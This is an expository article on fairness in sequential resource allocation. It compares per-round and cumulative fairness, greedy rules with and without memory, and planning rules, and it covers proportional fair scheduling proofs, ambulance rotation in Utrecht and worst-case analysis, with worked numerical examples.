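# Myopic and non-myopic fairness in sequential resource allocation: when correcting unfairness now makes later outcomes worse

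## Fairness at each decision and fairness over the whole sequence

Sequential resource allocation is the problem of dividing a scarce resource among several recipients through a series of decisions. Food banks assign donations as they arrive, universities assign teaching every semester, and operators of shared computing clusters divide processor time among users whose needs change by the hour. A decision-maker who wants to be fair can assess fairness after each decision or at the end, based on the total each recipient received.

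The two checks often give different results. Making each decision as even as possible can lead to very uneven totals, and aiming for even totals may require decisions that look unfair at the time. A rule is *myopic* if it ignores the effects of the current decision on later rounds. Myopic rules are simple and easy to explain, and in some settings no more elaborate rule does better. In others, they leave the worst-off recipient with much less than a rule that considers later rounds would.

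### The basic model

Most research on the question starts from one simple model. There are n recipients and T rounds. In each round some resource arrives, either a divisible one, like processor time, or an item that has to go to one recipient whole. The decision-maker allocates it and cannot take it back later. Write uᵢ(t) for the benefit, or utility, that recipient i gets in round t. Utilities add up over time, so the cumulative utility of recipient i after T rounds is

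Uᵢ(T) = uᵢ(1) + uᵢ(2) + … + uᵢ(T).

Adding up what each recipient receives over time is a substantial assumption, because it treats three meals on Monday followed by two days without food as equal in value to one meal a day for three days. It also leaves out cases where an early allocation changes what a recipient can do with a later one. Those cases need a different model.

Versions of the model differ in what the decision-maker knows about future rounds. In some, the decision-maker knows everything in advance. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (Goldberg, Robinson and Teh, 2026) mentions a housing authority that knows when each new unit will be ready. In other versions, the decision-maker knows only a set of probabilities, or learns nothing about an item until it arrives.

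### Three measures of fairness

Max-min fairness is the aim of making the worst-off recipient as well off as possible, that is, of maximising

min {U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ}.

Its *leximin* refinement then does the same for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. *Nash welfare* is the product

U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ.

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising log U₁ + log U₂ + … + log Uₙ, which engineers call proportional fairness. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. The first has the larger sum, but its minimum and its product are both zero, so max-min fairness and Nash welfare both rank the second higher. The two measures can also disagree. Nash welfare ranks totals of (2, 9) above (4, 4) because the product is 18 rather than 16, while max-min fairness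 ranks (4, 4) higher because its minimum is 4 rather than 2.

*Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) uses α-fairness to treat the sum, the product and the minimum as members of one family. The decision-maker adds up (U¹⁻ᵅ − 1)/(1 − α) over all recipients, where U is each recipient's utility, or log U when α is 1. A larger α means a stronger aversion to inequality. The objective is the sum of utilities when α is 0 and Nash welfare when α is 1, and it approaches max-min fairness as α grows without limit.

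*Envy* works differently, because it compares what people hold. If Aᵢ is everything recipient i has received so far, and vᵢ is the value that i puts on a bundle, then the envy of i toward j is

max {0, vᵢ(Aⱼ) − vᵢ(Aᵢ)}.

The formula uses only i's own valuation, so unlike max-min fairness, it does not assume that one unit of utility means the same to two different people. With indivisible items, some envy is unavoidable because two people may want the only item, so *Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah) also uses weaker standards. One is proportionality up to one good (PROP1), which requires that each recipient would reach a 1/n share of the whole, by their own valuation, if given one more good.

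### Judging the round or judging the total

A decision-maker can apply an objective such as Nash welfare to each round separately or to the totals. Let F stand for the objective and u(t) for the list of everyone's utilities in round t. *Per-round fairness*, which Si Salem and his co-authors call slot-fairness, scores a sequence by averaging F over the rounds:

[F(u(1)) + F(u(2)) + … + F(u(T))] / T.

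*Cumulative fairness*, their horizon-fairness, averages the utilities first and applies F once:

F([u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T)] / T).

The two expressions are equal if F is a plain sum, but they differ, sometimes by a lot, if F penalises inequality. Si Salem and colleagues illustrate this with two recipients and a decision-maker who must pick one number x between 0 and 3 and use it in every round. In odd rounds, the first recipient gets 1 + x and the second gets 1 − x. In even rounds, both get 1 + x. The best choice is x = 0.5 when Nash welfare is measured round by round and x = 3 when it is measured on the totals.

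The second recipient averages 1 per round either way, because even rounds make up for the losses in odd ones. Requiring fairness in every round lowers the first recipient's average from 4 to 1.5 without raising the second's. The *price of fairness*, the share of total utility lost when a fairness requirement applies, is one half for the per-round objective and zero for the cumulative one. The example favors the cumulative view, though. At x = 3 the second recipient gets a utility of −2 in every odd round, and the model treats that as harmless as long as the next round makes up for it.

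Some standards fall between fairness at each decision and fairness over the whole sequence. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. Under the cheaper plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. Under the other, each gets 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans end at 40,000 doses each, but under the cheaper one country A is ahead at the end of each of the first three months. The paper distinguishes long-term fairness, assessed only at the end, from periodic fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed after every step. Cookson and colleagues have a similar standard of fairness "up to each day". It is stricter than fairness at the end, but unlike per-round fairness, it can allow a very lopsided delivery that corrects an earlier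 imbalance.

### What goes into the decision

How to judge a sequence of decisions is a separate question from what information a rule uses to make each one, though writers on the subject often conflate the two. There are three main possibilities for what information the rule uses.

A *memoryless rule* makes the current round as fair as possible and ignores earlier and later rounds. A *greedy rule with memory* makes the running totals as fair as possible after the current decision by choosing the allocation that maximises F(U(t−1) + u(t)), where U(t−1) lists what everyone has so far. It also ignores later rounds. A *planning rule* evaluates the current decision by its expected effect on the fairness of the final totals, F(U(T)).

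*Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that illustrates all three approaches. Over the past four semesters, one lecturer taught 8.5 courses and a colleague taught 3.5. Three more courses now need a teacher. The memoryless rule splits them evenly, 1.5 each, and would do the same every semester, so the gap of five would never close. The greedy rule with memory gives all three to the colleague and cuts the gap to two. Now suppose the department knows that the first lecturer cannot teach next semester, so the colleague will have to teach all three of that semester's courses. Under the greedy rule, the colleague would then end up with 9.5 courses and the first lecturer with 8.5. A planner instead gives the first lecturer half a course now and the colleague 2.5, so that both have taught 9 by the end of next semester.

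Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, use "myopic" for rules that forget the past. The definition given at the start concerns the future, so a rule with perfect memory can still be myopic. The memoryless rule and the greedy rule with memory are both myopic in this sense. Memory can also be partial. Kumar and Yeoh multiply the remembered total by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new round, so that old advantages fade. A factor of 0 gives the memoryless rule and a factor of 1 gives full memory.

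### Why memory matters: lending to a common pool

The first worked example, from shared computing, is the model in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* by Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues. Participants pool their resources and draw on them over many rounds as their demands change. Each unit a participant receives is worth 1 to them up to their demand for that round, and any unit beyond that is worth nothing.

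Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, consider three owners who each contribute one unit per round to a shared pool for three rounds. The first two owners want 2 units in every round. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. Each owner therefore wants 6 units in total, and the pool supplies 9.

The memoryless max-min rule splits the first round's three units equally between the two owners who want them, 1.5 each, and does the same in the second round. In the third round all three owners want more than one unit, so each gets one. The greedy rule with memory makes the same choices in the first two rounds, after which the running totals are 3, 3 and 0. In the third round it gives all three units to the third owner, bringing each owner's total to 3.

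| Owner | Demands | Memoryless rule | Total | Greedy rule with memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Second | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 |
| Third | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3 |

Both rules hand out nine useful units, so they differ only in who gets them. The rule with memory raises the minimum from 1 to 3 and the product from 16 to 27. Without a pool, the first two owners would have used their own unit each round and ended with 3 each, while the third would have wasted two units and ended with 1. Pooling puts those two units to use. Under the memoryless rule, the whole gain goes to the two owners who borrowed them, and the lender is no better off than without the pool. Under the rule with memory, the lender gets the whole gain.

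Zahedi and Freeman call the two rules static and dynamic max-min fairness. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) defines the dynamic rule formally. Each round's amounts are chosen so that past totals plus new amounts are max-min fair, with nobody receiving more than they demand. This version can also guarantee each user some fraction of an equal share in every round. Such guarantees matter because, without them, the dynamic rule can leave an owner worse off under some demands than if they had used only their own resources. Later designs such as Karma and credit fairness aim to address this problem.

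The rule with memory did as well as any planner could have done here, since nine units cannot be split more fairly than 3, 3 and 3. This was partly luck, because the third owner arrived in the last round with a demand large enough to absorb the entire correction. If that owner had wanted only one unit, the totals would have been 4, 4 and 1, even with perfect memory. A rule that corrects imbalances after they occur depends on later rounds that make the correction possible.

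### Why foresight matters: two items

Suppose recipient A has 0 so far and recipient B has 0.5. Two indivisible items will arrive, and the decision-maker knows what they are. The first is worth 1 to either recipient. The second is worth 1 to A and nothing to B.

The greedy rule with memory gives the first item to A, the worse-off recipient. The running totals are then (1, 0.5), and their minimum and product are both 0.5. If B got the item instead, the totals would be (0, 1.5), and their minimum and product would both be zero. The second item is useful only to A, so the greedy rule ends at (2, 0.5).

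Giving the first item to B ends at (1, 1.5). The minimum is 1 instead of 0.5 and the product is 1.5 instead of 1, while the sum is 2.5 either way. The first round looks bad because the gap between A and B grows from 0.5 to 1.5 in favour of B, who already had more. The choice is justified because the first item is B's only chance to receive one, while A will have another.

Memory alone does not help with this. A memoryless rule gives no basis for preferring either recipient for the first item, since one gets 1 and the other 0 either way, so the choice might as well be random. Adding memory makes the rule choose the wrong recipient every time. This argument assumes that the second item is certain. If it is only likely, the right choice depends on how likely.

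The loss can be much larger than half a unit. Goldberg and colleagues construct a sequence for two recipients with identical valuations in which many small items worth 99 in total come first, followed by one item worth 100. If there are 100 small items worth 0.99 each, a rule that keeps the running totals level alternates between the recipients, so each has 49.5 when the big item arrives, and the final gap is 100. A planner gives every small item to one recipient and the big one to the other, so the final totals are 99 and 100.

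They give the example to warn against the planner's solution. They propose measuring unfairness by *cumulative maximum envy*, which adds up the largest envy between any two recipients after each item. With 100 small items, the planner's solution scores about 5,000 and alternating scores 149.5, because under the planner's solution one recipient falls further behind throughout the sequence. The measure also reverses the earlier conclusion about A and B. Suppose A would value B's starting half unit at 0.5, as B does. Then the largest envy at the end is 0.5 on both paths, but after the first item it is 0.5 if A got it and 1.5 if B did, so minimizing cumulative envy means helping A first. In these examples, foresight helps only a decision-maker who cares about final totals, and even then only under some objectives.

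### Why totals resist step-by-step optimisation

If a decision-maker only wanted to maximize the sum of utilities, and decisions did not affect later opportunities, it could treat each round as a separate problem. Maximizing the sum in each round would also maximize the sum over all rounds. Fairness objectives cannot be split by round in this way because they are nonlinear functions of the recipients' total utilities.

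Nash welfare illustrates the difficulty. A small extra benefit to recipient i raises log Uᵢ by roughly the benefit divided by Uᵢ, where Uᵢ is the *final* total, including rounds that have not happened yet. The right weight for each recipient now therefore depends on how well they will do in later rounds. A greedy rule uses the current total instead, which gives the wrong priority in the two-item example. On current totals, A is needier because A has 0. But the second item can only go to A, and counting it in advance makes the totals 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is needier. Greedy rules are still popular. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer study two greedy algorithms for maximizing long-term Nash welfare, one of which is the classic Proportional Fair algorithm.

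The past matters for the same reason. Standard methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, assume that the best action depends only on the current state of the environment and not on how that state arose. Fan and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly for Nash welfare. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives one unit. The program then chooses one user to leave out, and everyone else gets a unit. If the program has a record of who received the first unit, it can leave out that user, and all n finish with 1. If it uses only the current state, it picks the right user with probability 1/n, and any other choice leaves someone with nothing and makes the product zero. With a hundred users, a program without the record loses, on average, 99% of the achievable welfare.

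The usual repair is to include the running totals in the state, as Alamdari and colleagues do. This makes the problem well-behaved in theory but much bigger, because the totals can take more and more values over time. Giving older rounds less weight limits this growth. Kumar and Yeoh prove that if the remembered total is multiplied by 0.9 each round, for instance, it never exceeds ten times the most that anyone can gain in one round. The problem is hard even when nothing is left to chance. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is then still APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless P equals NP.

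When outcomes are random, we must also choose whether to measure fairness on each person's expected total or to measure the welfare of each outcome and then average. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a single unit. Their expected totals are equal, at 0.5 each, but every outcome leaves one of them with nothing, so the expected Nash welfare is zero. Fan and colleagues optimise the expected welfare of outcomes so that a policy isn't counted as fair when every run of it is unfair.

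### Reasons for judging rounds and reasons for judging totals

Philosophers debated a version of this question well before computer scientists did, and their common view is that equality concerns whole lives. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1991 that its subject is the prospective quality of people's "lives as a whole". *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) sets out the main objection, which comes from Dennis McKerlie. Suppose half the population has welfare of 10, 10, 0 and 0 over four periods of life and the other half has 0, 0, 10 and 10. Everyone's total is 20, the same as if everyone had 5 in each period, so someone who looks only at totals has no reason to object. McKerlie called this "changing places egalitarianism" and thought it left out something important.

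There are also practical reasons not to rely on later compensation. It helps only people who are still there to receive it, and people move away, die, or cannot wait for food or treatment. The promise of compensation also depends on a forecast that recipients may be unable to check. Cookson and colleagues observe that a decision-maker may be confident that things will even out, while recipients may not find this very reassuring. Goldberg and colleagues add that large early imbalances can create lasting disadvantages and reduce trust.

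Much of this case is compatible with judging totals. If an early vaccine dose prevents more illness than a late one, the utilities should reflect that, and the totals will then include the unfairness of making one country wait. If people may leave, a planner can include that in the forecast. But totals don't capture McKerlie's thought that it is bad for some to be far worse off than others for a time, even when they are fully compensated afterwards.

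But judging each period separately also has a drawback, because it ignores whether the same people lose every time. Galanis and Veneziani compare the population that changes places with one in which half the people have 10 in every period and the other half have 0. On most of the inequality measures in use, the two populations are equally bad when each period is judged separately, although half the people in the second never have anything.

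Measuring fairness by totals requires choosing when to start counting. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and that Bob then joins. A rule with full memory and a max-min aim gives Bob everything until he catches up, which in effect penalizes Alice for having participated alone. A memoryless rule avoids this, but it would also disregard ten rounds in which Bob was present and got nothing.

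## Proofs for repeated decisions in a stable setting

In the two-item example, a greedy rule with memory wrongly gave the first item to A, the only recipient who could use the second. Suppose the same pair of items arrives 100 times in a row. A planner gives B the first item of every pair and A the second, so the final totals are 100 for A and 100.5 for B. The greedy rule makes the same mistake only in the first pair, which leaves A with 2 and B with 0.5. After that, B is behind whenever an item arrives that both can use, so B gets all of those items, and the final totals are 101 for A and 99.5 for B. The product of the totals is 10,049.5 instead of 10,050, a loss of 0.005%, compared with a loss of a third when there was only one pair.

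The easiest case for a rule that looks only at the past is one where the same sort of decision keeps returning and the options, or the odds of each option, stay the same. Many of the proofs about this case come from engineers who schedule wireless transmissions.

### The proportional fair rule

A greedy rule for Nash welfare picks the option that maximises the sum of log(Uᵢ + uᵢ), where Uᵢ is recipient i's current total and uᵢ is what the option would add. Once totals are large compared with the benefits of a single round, log(U + u) is approximately log U + u/U. The log U terms are the same for every option, so they don't affect the choice. The rule therefore picks the option with the largest value of

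u₁/U₁ + u₂/U₂ + … + uₙ/Uₙ.

This is the *proportional fair rule*. It adds up everyone's percentage gains.

Suppose the totals are (4, 1) and the options are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The first option scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the second scores 1/1 = 1, so the rule picks the second, although the first would add more utility. Comparing the exact products gives the same choice, since 6 × 1 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8. The totals are now (4, 2) and the options tie. If the same two options keep returning and ties go to the first recipient, the rule then alternates, and after 101 rounds the totals are 104 and 52. Alternating maximizes the product of the long-run averages. If the first recipient gets a fraction p of the rounds, the averages per round are 2p and 1 − p, and their product is largest when p is one half.

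The approximation changes the choice only when an option benefits more than one recipient. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which two recipients have totals of 1 and 3, and the options add either (2, 3) or (3, 1) to those totals. The exact products are 18 and 16, so the greedy rule picks the first option. The percentage scores are 3 and 3⅓, so the proportional fair rule picks the second. The approximation leaves out the product of the two gains, u₁ × u₂, which matters less as the totals grow.

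The rule became known through mobile networks. A base station sends data to one phone at a time, in very short slots, and the speed at which each phone can receive data changes from slot to slot. Always serving the fastest phone would mean rarely serving those with weak signals. The proportional fair rule serves the phone whose current speed is highest relative to its own average so far. Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, work out a case with two phones whose mean speeds are 572 and 128 bits per slot, under a standard model of signal fading. Taking turns would give them 286 and 64. The proportional fair rule also gives each phone half of the slots, but they tend to be slots when its signal is unusually good, so the phones get 429 and 96. Both gain 50%, but proportional fairness doesn't aim to make them equal, and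 the first still receives more than four times as much data as the second.

### Why the rule approaches the long-run optimum

The right weights depend on the final totals, but in a stable setting a greedy rule can do almost as well using the totals so far. If each recipient's average per round stabilizes, their total after all T rounds will be roughly T/t times their total after t rounds. That factor is the same for all recipients, so it doesn't affect which option scores highest.

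This shows why the rule could work, but it doesn't prove that the averages settle at the best point. Kushner and Whiting point out that the rule always moves the averages in the available direction that improves the objective fastest, but the available directions depend on the current averages, so the rule isn't guaranteed in advance to reach the best point.

*Optimal Convergence and Adaptation for Utility Optimal Opportunistic Scheduling* (Neely, 2017) gives the clearest proof that it does. Let x(t) be the list of average utilities after t rounds, F the fairness objective, and x\* the best long-run average any rule could achieve, including one that knows all the probabilities. The proof has four steps.

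1. In round t, the averages move 1/t of the way from x(t−1) towards that round's utilities. The rule picks the option with the largest weighted sum of utilities, using the slopes of F at x(t−1) as weights. For Nash welfare, these weights are proportional to 1/Uᵢ.
2. Someone who knew the probabilities could achieve x\* on average by using the same lottery over options in every round. The rule picks the highest-scoring option under the current weights, so its choice scores at least as well as the lottery's.
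3. F is concave, meaning that extra utility counts for less the more a recipient has. It follows that a full step in the direction of x\*, valued at the current slopes, is worth at least the whole remaining gap, g(t−1) = F(x\*) − F(x(t−1)). The actual step is 1/t as long, so it closes at least 1/t of the gap on average.
4. The slopes change slightly during the step. The resulting error is at most c/t², where c depends on how sharply F curves and on how much a recipient can gain in one round.

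Together these give g(t) ≤ (1 − 1/t) g(t−1) + c/t². Multiplying by t gives

t g(t) ≤ (t−1) g(t−1) + c/t,

and adding this up over all rounds gives

g(T) ≤ c (1 + log T)/T.

The expected gap therefore shrinks to zero. It is at most 0.0079c after 1,000 rounds and 0.0010c after 10,000.

Neely also proves that no rule can do much better without knowing the probabilities. In the example used for the proof, two users share a channel, and in some rounds, possibly including the first, either could use it. If the first user will usually be the only one able to transmit later, the second should go now, and vice versa. Without the probabilities, any rule risks choosing the wrong user, and one mistake in T rounds lowers the result by an amount proportional to 1/T. This example is a random version of the two-item problem. Knowing the probabilities can improve the result by at most an amount of order (log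 T)/T.

Neely's proof assumes that each round's options are an independent draw from one fixed distribution, that utilities are bounded, and that F is smooth. The logarithm fails the last condition because its slope is infinite at zero, so Neely uses log(1 + βx) with a large β. Kushner and Whiting similarly add a small constant to each total. Their result is less precise, with no rate of convergence, but it allows speeds that are correlated over time and between users, and even conditions that cycle in a fixed pattern. They prove that the averages approach the same point from any start, and that any policy that settles at another point achieves a lower objective. Stolyar (2005), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of the Gradient Scheduling Algorithm for Multiuser Throughput Allocation*, proves that the rule is optimal in the long run for concave objectives in general, including when several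 users receive service at once and the choices are discrete.

More recent work extends these results to fair division. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) studies indivisible items whose values are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and proves that the exact greedy rule comes within about 1/T of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024) bounds the expected loss of Nash welfare for some arrival patterns that are not independent draws.

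### Choices that affect everyone at once

Freeman and colleagues study decisions that can benefit several people, such as where a group of friends should eat. Suppose two people face the same three options in every round, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to them. Maximising Nash welfare round by round means picking (1, 1) every time, so each person averages 1. Alternating between the other two options would give each an average of 1.5.

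A greedy rule with memory reaches the better pattern without a forecast. It takes (1, 1) in the first round because only that option leaves nobody at zero. In the second round all three options give a product of 4, so the rule may start alternating between the two lopsided options then. If it doesn't, it starts in the third round, because from equal totals of k, a lopsided option gives a product of (k + 3) × k, which exceeds the (k + 1)² from (1, 1) once k is greater than 1. The proportional fair rule never picks (1, 1).

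The paper's two algorithms are these two rules, the exact greedy one and the proportional fair one. Both have a problem while someone still has nothing, because the greedy rule's product is then zero and the proportional fair rule's weight 1/U is undefined. Freeman and colleagues solve this by treating such people as having an infinitesimal amount, which gives them very high priority.

Their main guarantee for the proportional fair rule concerns its behaviour as a procedure. They list four properties:

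- Multiplying one person's valuations by a constant never changes the choice.
- When totals are equal, replacing a person who values several options with several people who each value one option at 1 doesn't change the choice, provided that each option keeps the same total support.
- When totals are equal and each person values only one option, at 1, the option with the most supporters wins.
- The rule never picks an option if some mixture of the others would be at least as good for everyone who still has nothing, and better for at least one of them. A related condition covers ties.

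Any rule with all four properties makes only choices that the proportional fair rule could also make. The exact greedy rule has only the first and third properties. These results are a reason to accept the proportional fair rule as a procedure, but they don't limit how far Nash welfare can fall short of the optimum on a particular sequence.

For evidence on that, the paper uses data from twelve applications running on Spark, a system for processing large datasets. In each of 497 rounds, two of the twelve could receive extra electrical power, and an application's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Both rules reached about 80% of the Nash welfare of an optimal plan that knew all 497 rounds in advance, and the exact greedy rule did slightly better. Nash welfare here is the product of twelve utilities, so 80% of the optimum corresponds to a geometric mean only about 2% below the optimal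 plan's.

The data did not fit the assumptions of the convergence proofs very well, because an application that could use extra power in one round could often use it in the next. A third algorithm, whose guarantees assume that rounds arrive in random order, did relatively poorly. But this was a single dataset, and every application received a base level of power whatever the rule decided, which limited how badly any rule could do.

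### When spreading fairness over time helps

The restaurant example depends on the two people being unable to mix the options. If they could, combining half of (3, 0) with half of (0, 3) would give them (1.5, 1.5) in a single round, and taking turns would gain them nothing.

Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021) prove this in general in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*. In their model, the same set of options is available in each of T rounds, and the decision-maker knows this from the start. Their Theorem 9 covers cases where the set is convex (any mixture of two options is also an option) and benefits are linear in the allocation. In these cases, judging fairness over T rounds gives the same best result as judging it over one. The proof takes the best plan for T rounds and averages its allocations. The average is also an option, so the decision-maker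 can use it in every round, and everyone ends with the same total benefit as under the plan. The argument doesn't depend on a particular fairness measure, so it works for both Nash welfare and max-min fairness.

In this case, even a memoryless rule is enough, but only if the options stay the same. The example from Si Salem and colleagues, in which the decision-maker picks a number between 0 and 3, also has a convex set and linear benefits. Judging each round separately gave worse results there because the benefits differed between odd and even rounds.

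With indivisible resources, spreading fairness over time does help. Suppose one item arrives per round and is worth 2 to the first recipient and 1 to the second. No single round can be equal, but after three rounds, with one item for the first recipient and two for the second, both have 2. Lodi and colleagues prove in Theorem 11 how long this takes in general. Suppose there are *a* identical items per round, recipient i values each at a whole number vᵢ, and L is the least common multiple of these values. The smallest number of rounds that can give everyone the same positive total is

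(L/v₁ + L/v₂ + … + L/vₙ)/a, rounded up.

This is because the shared total must be a multiple of every vᵢ, so it is at least L, and recipient i needs L/vᵢ items to reach L. Some rounds along the way are inefficient because items go to people who value them less. If v₁ is the highest value and vₙ the lowest, the decision-maker may have to accept rounds that lose a share 1 − min(vₙ/v₁, 1/a) of the greatest possible benefit. In the example, this share is one half.

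Perfect equality can take a long time to reach, even when the values are similar. With one item per round and values of 3, 4 and 5, it takes 47 rounds. In an example by Lodi and colleagues, where each recipient also benefits a little from the other's item, it takes 1,109 rounds. However, 15 rounds are enough to bring the two totals within 0.1% of each other. They note that a horizon of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, would be useless for most purposes.

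The practical application is ambulance placement in Utrecht. The model divides the region into 217 zones, with 19 ambulances and 18 possible bases. A zone counts as covered on a given day if enough ambulances can reach it within 15 minutes. The number required ranges from one to four, depending on population density. Each day's placement must cover at least 95% of zones, and the aim is to minimise the difference in coverage over 30 days between the most and least covered zones.

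In the best plan, the most covered zones have cover on all 30 days and the least covered on 22. This is a large improvement on leaving the ambulances in place, which would leave at least one zone without cover for the whole month. We can infer this because a fixed placement that covered every zone would have reduced the difference between zones to zero. Lowering the daily requirement to 90% of zones raises the minimum to 23 days, and lowering it to 85% raises it to 25. Restricting movement has a bigger effect. If at most 30% of the fleet can change base from one day to the next, the best plan found within the 20-minute time limit covers the worst-off zone on only 15 days. The experiments don't include a greedy rule for comparison, so they measure the benefit of rotating ambulances but not of planning the rotation in advance.

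### Minimising gaps and raising the worst-off

One might expect a greedy rule with memory to be safe when the options never change and the decision-maker knows them all. Lodi and colleagues show in Theorem 18 that it can still fail. There are three recipients and one indivisible resource per round, which can go to any of three places. The resulting utilities are

- option A: (ε, 0, 0)
- option B: (½, 1, 0)
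- option C: (½, 0, 1)

where ε is a positive number below one half. With two rounds, choosing B and then C gives everyone exactly 1. This is the fairest plan and also the most efficient.

A greedy rule that minimises the gap between the highest and lowest running totals picks A in the first round, because A leaves a gap of ε while B and C each leave a gap of 1. In the second round, picking A again would give totals of (2ε, 0, 0) and a gap of 2ε. B would give (½ + ε, 1, 0) and a gap of 1, and C would be no better. The rule therefore picks A again and ends at (2ε, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1).

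More rounds don't help, because choosing A always produces the smallest gap in the next round. At totals of (kε, 0, 0), choosing A again makes the gap (k + 1)ε, while choosing B or C would make it at least kε + ½. If ε is 0.01, the totals after 100 rounds are (1, 0, 0), whereas alternating between B and C would have given everyone 50.

Greedy leximin solves the same problem. In the first round, every option leaves someone at zero, so the rule compares the second-lowest totals, which are 0 under A and ½ under B or C. Suppose it picks B, giving (½, 1, 0). In the second round, only C helps the third recipient, so choosing C brings the totals to (1, 1, 1). The exact greedy rule for Nash welfare makes the same choices.

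The failure therefore comes from the objective of minimising a gap, which favours giving everyone very little because a small benefit to one person creates only a small gap. The objective does not account for B making two people better off than A does and nobody worse off. Requiring a minimum level of efficiency would also solve the problem. Option A produces a total of ε, against 1.5 for the others, so any minimum between those totals rules it out, and the gap-minimising rule then picks B and C in turn. The ambulance model sets such a minimum by requiring 95% of zones to be covered every day.

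However, greedy leximin isn't safe in general, as the restaurant example shows. When the options are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and both people have a total of k, choosing (1, 1) raises the minimum to k + 1, while either of the others leaves it at k. Greedy leximin therefore picks (1, 1) in every round, and each person averages 1 per round instead of the 1.5 they would get from alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Alternating raises the minimum by 3 every two rounds, but the rule never starts because the first of those rounds doesn't raise the minimum.

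Nash welfare avoids this trap because it increases when either person is helped. The other members of the α-fairness family with a finite α also avoid it, although a stronger aversion to inequality can delay the switch to alternating. With α equal to 2, the greedy rule begins to alternate in the fourth or fifth round. Under max-min fairness, which is the limit of the family as α goes to infinity, the greedy rule never begins to alternate.

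A decision-maker who wants max-min fairness still doesn't need a forecast, but does need a different rule. Neely describes an older method, drift-plus-penalty, that works even if the objective isn't smooth. It tracks how far each recipient has fallen behind a target and uses these shortfalls as weights. It is slower, taking on the order of 1/ε² rounds to come within ε of the optimum, compared with roughly 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, for the proportional fair approach with a smooth objective.

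### When a greedy rule with memory is enough

The proofs support a greedy rule with memory if the objective is smooth and concave and rises with everyone's total. Nash welfare meets these conditions once small constants keep the totals away from zero. The proofs also require that future options don't depend on earlier decisions and that the options always come from the same distribution or repeating cycle. If an opponent can choose the sequence, the guarantees for the greedy Nash rule are different and weaker, as in *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025).

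A change in the distribution can worsen a rule's decisions for a long time, because its running totals still reflect the old conditions. Neely gives an example in which a rule averages over 1,000 slots before the probabilities change, and may then need a million slots to offset the old data. Giving old rounds less weight over time, as Kumar and Yeoh do, lets the rule adapt. But the averages then never settle completely, and some loss remains however long the process runs. Reducing the weights more slowly makes this loss smaller but also slows adaptation.

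The proofs also require the recipients to stay the same. Kushner and Whiting note that a new user who starts with a recorded total of zero will take slots even when their signal is very poor. They suggest starting newcomers at an estimate of their long-run average. This would also reduce the problem of Alice and Bob, since Bob would no longer receive everything while he caught up. The proofs take each recipient's demands as given, although people who share a computing cluster may have reasons to misstate theirs.

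Finally, there must be enough rounds for early mistakes to become small in comparison, and the decision-maker must care about the final totals rather than the path to them. In a stable setting, where the options are the same every round, the totals depend only on how often the plan uses each option, so a planner can use them in any order. Lodi and colleagues suggest choosing the order that keeps unfairness lowest along the way. This requires solving a second optimisation problem, which may be hard for long horizons.

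## Proofs for sequences that nobody can predict

The proofs for stable settings assume that the same options, or the same odds, keep recurring. A food bank can't assume that, because next month's donations may be very different from this month's. Computer scientists therefore also ask what a rule can guarantee on every possible sequence. In this *worst-case analysis*, they imagine an adversary who chooses the items and their values to make the outcome as unfair as possible, and they measure the rule by its result against that adversary. A rule can do far better on ordinary data than its worst-case guarantee.

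An *adaptive adversary* picks each item after seeing who got the earlier ones, while an *oblivious adversary* fixes the whole sequence in advance. The difference matters only for rules that involve chance, because an oblivious adversary can predict every choice a deterministic rule will make and fix the same sequence an adaptive one would have produced.

A rule can do badly in the worst case because it is greedy or because it lacks information about the future. Comparing it with the best plan in hindsight measures the combined loss from both causes. To isolate the loss from being greedy, we have to compare the greedy rule with the best rule that has the same information.

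### Three greedy rules for indivisible items

Choo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division*, study indivisible items whose values become known only on arrival, and nobody knows how many items will come. The aim is PROP1 or the weaker α-PROP1, which requires only a fraction α of the 1/n share. They examine three greedy rules:

- Give the item to the recipient who values it most relative to their total value for everything that has arrived.
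- Give it to the least satisfied recipient, whose bundle is the smallest fraction of that total.
- Give it to the recipient whose PROP1 ratio would be lowest without it.

For each rule and every α above zero, there is a sequence on which the rule fails to reach α-PROP1.

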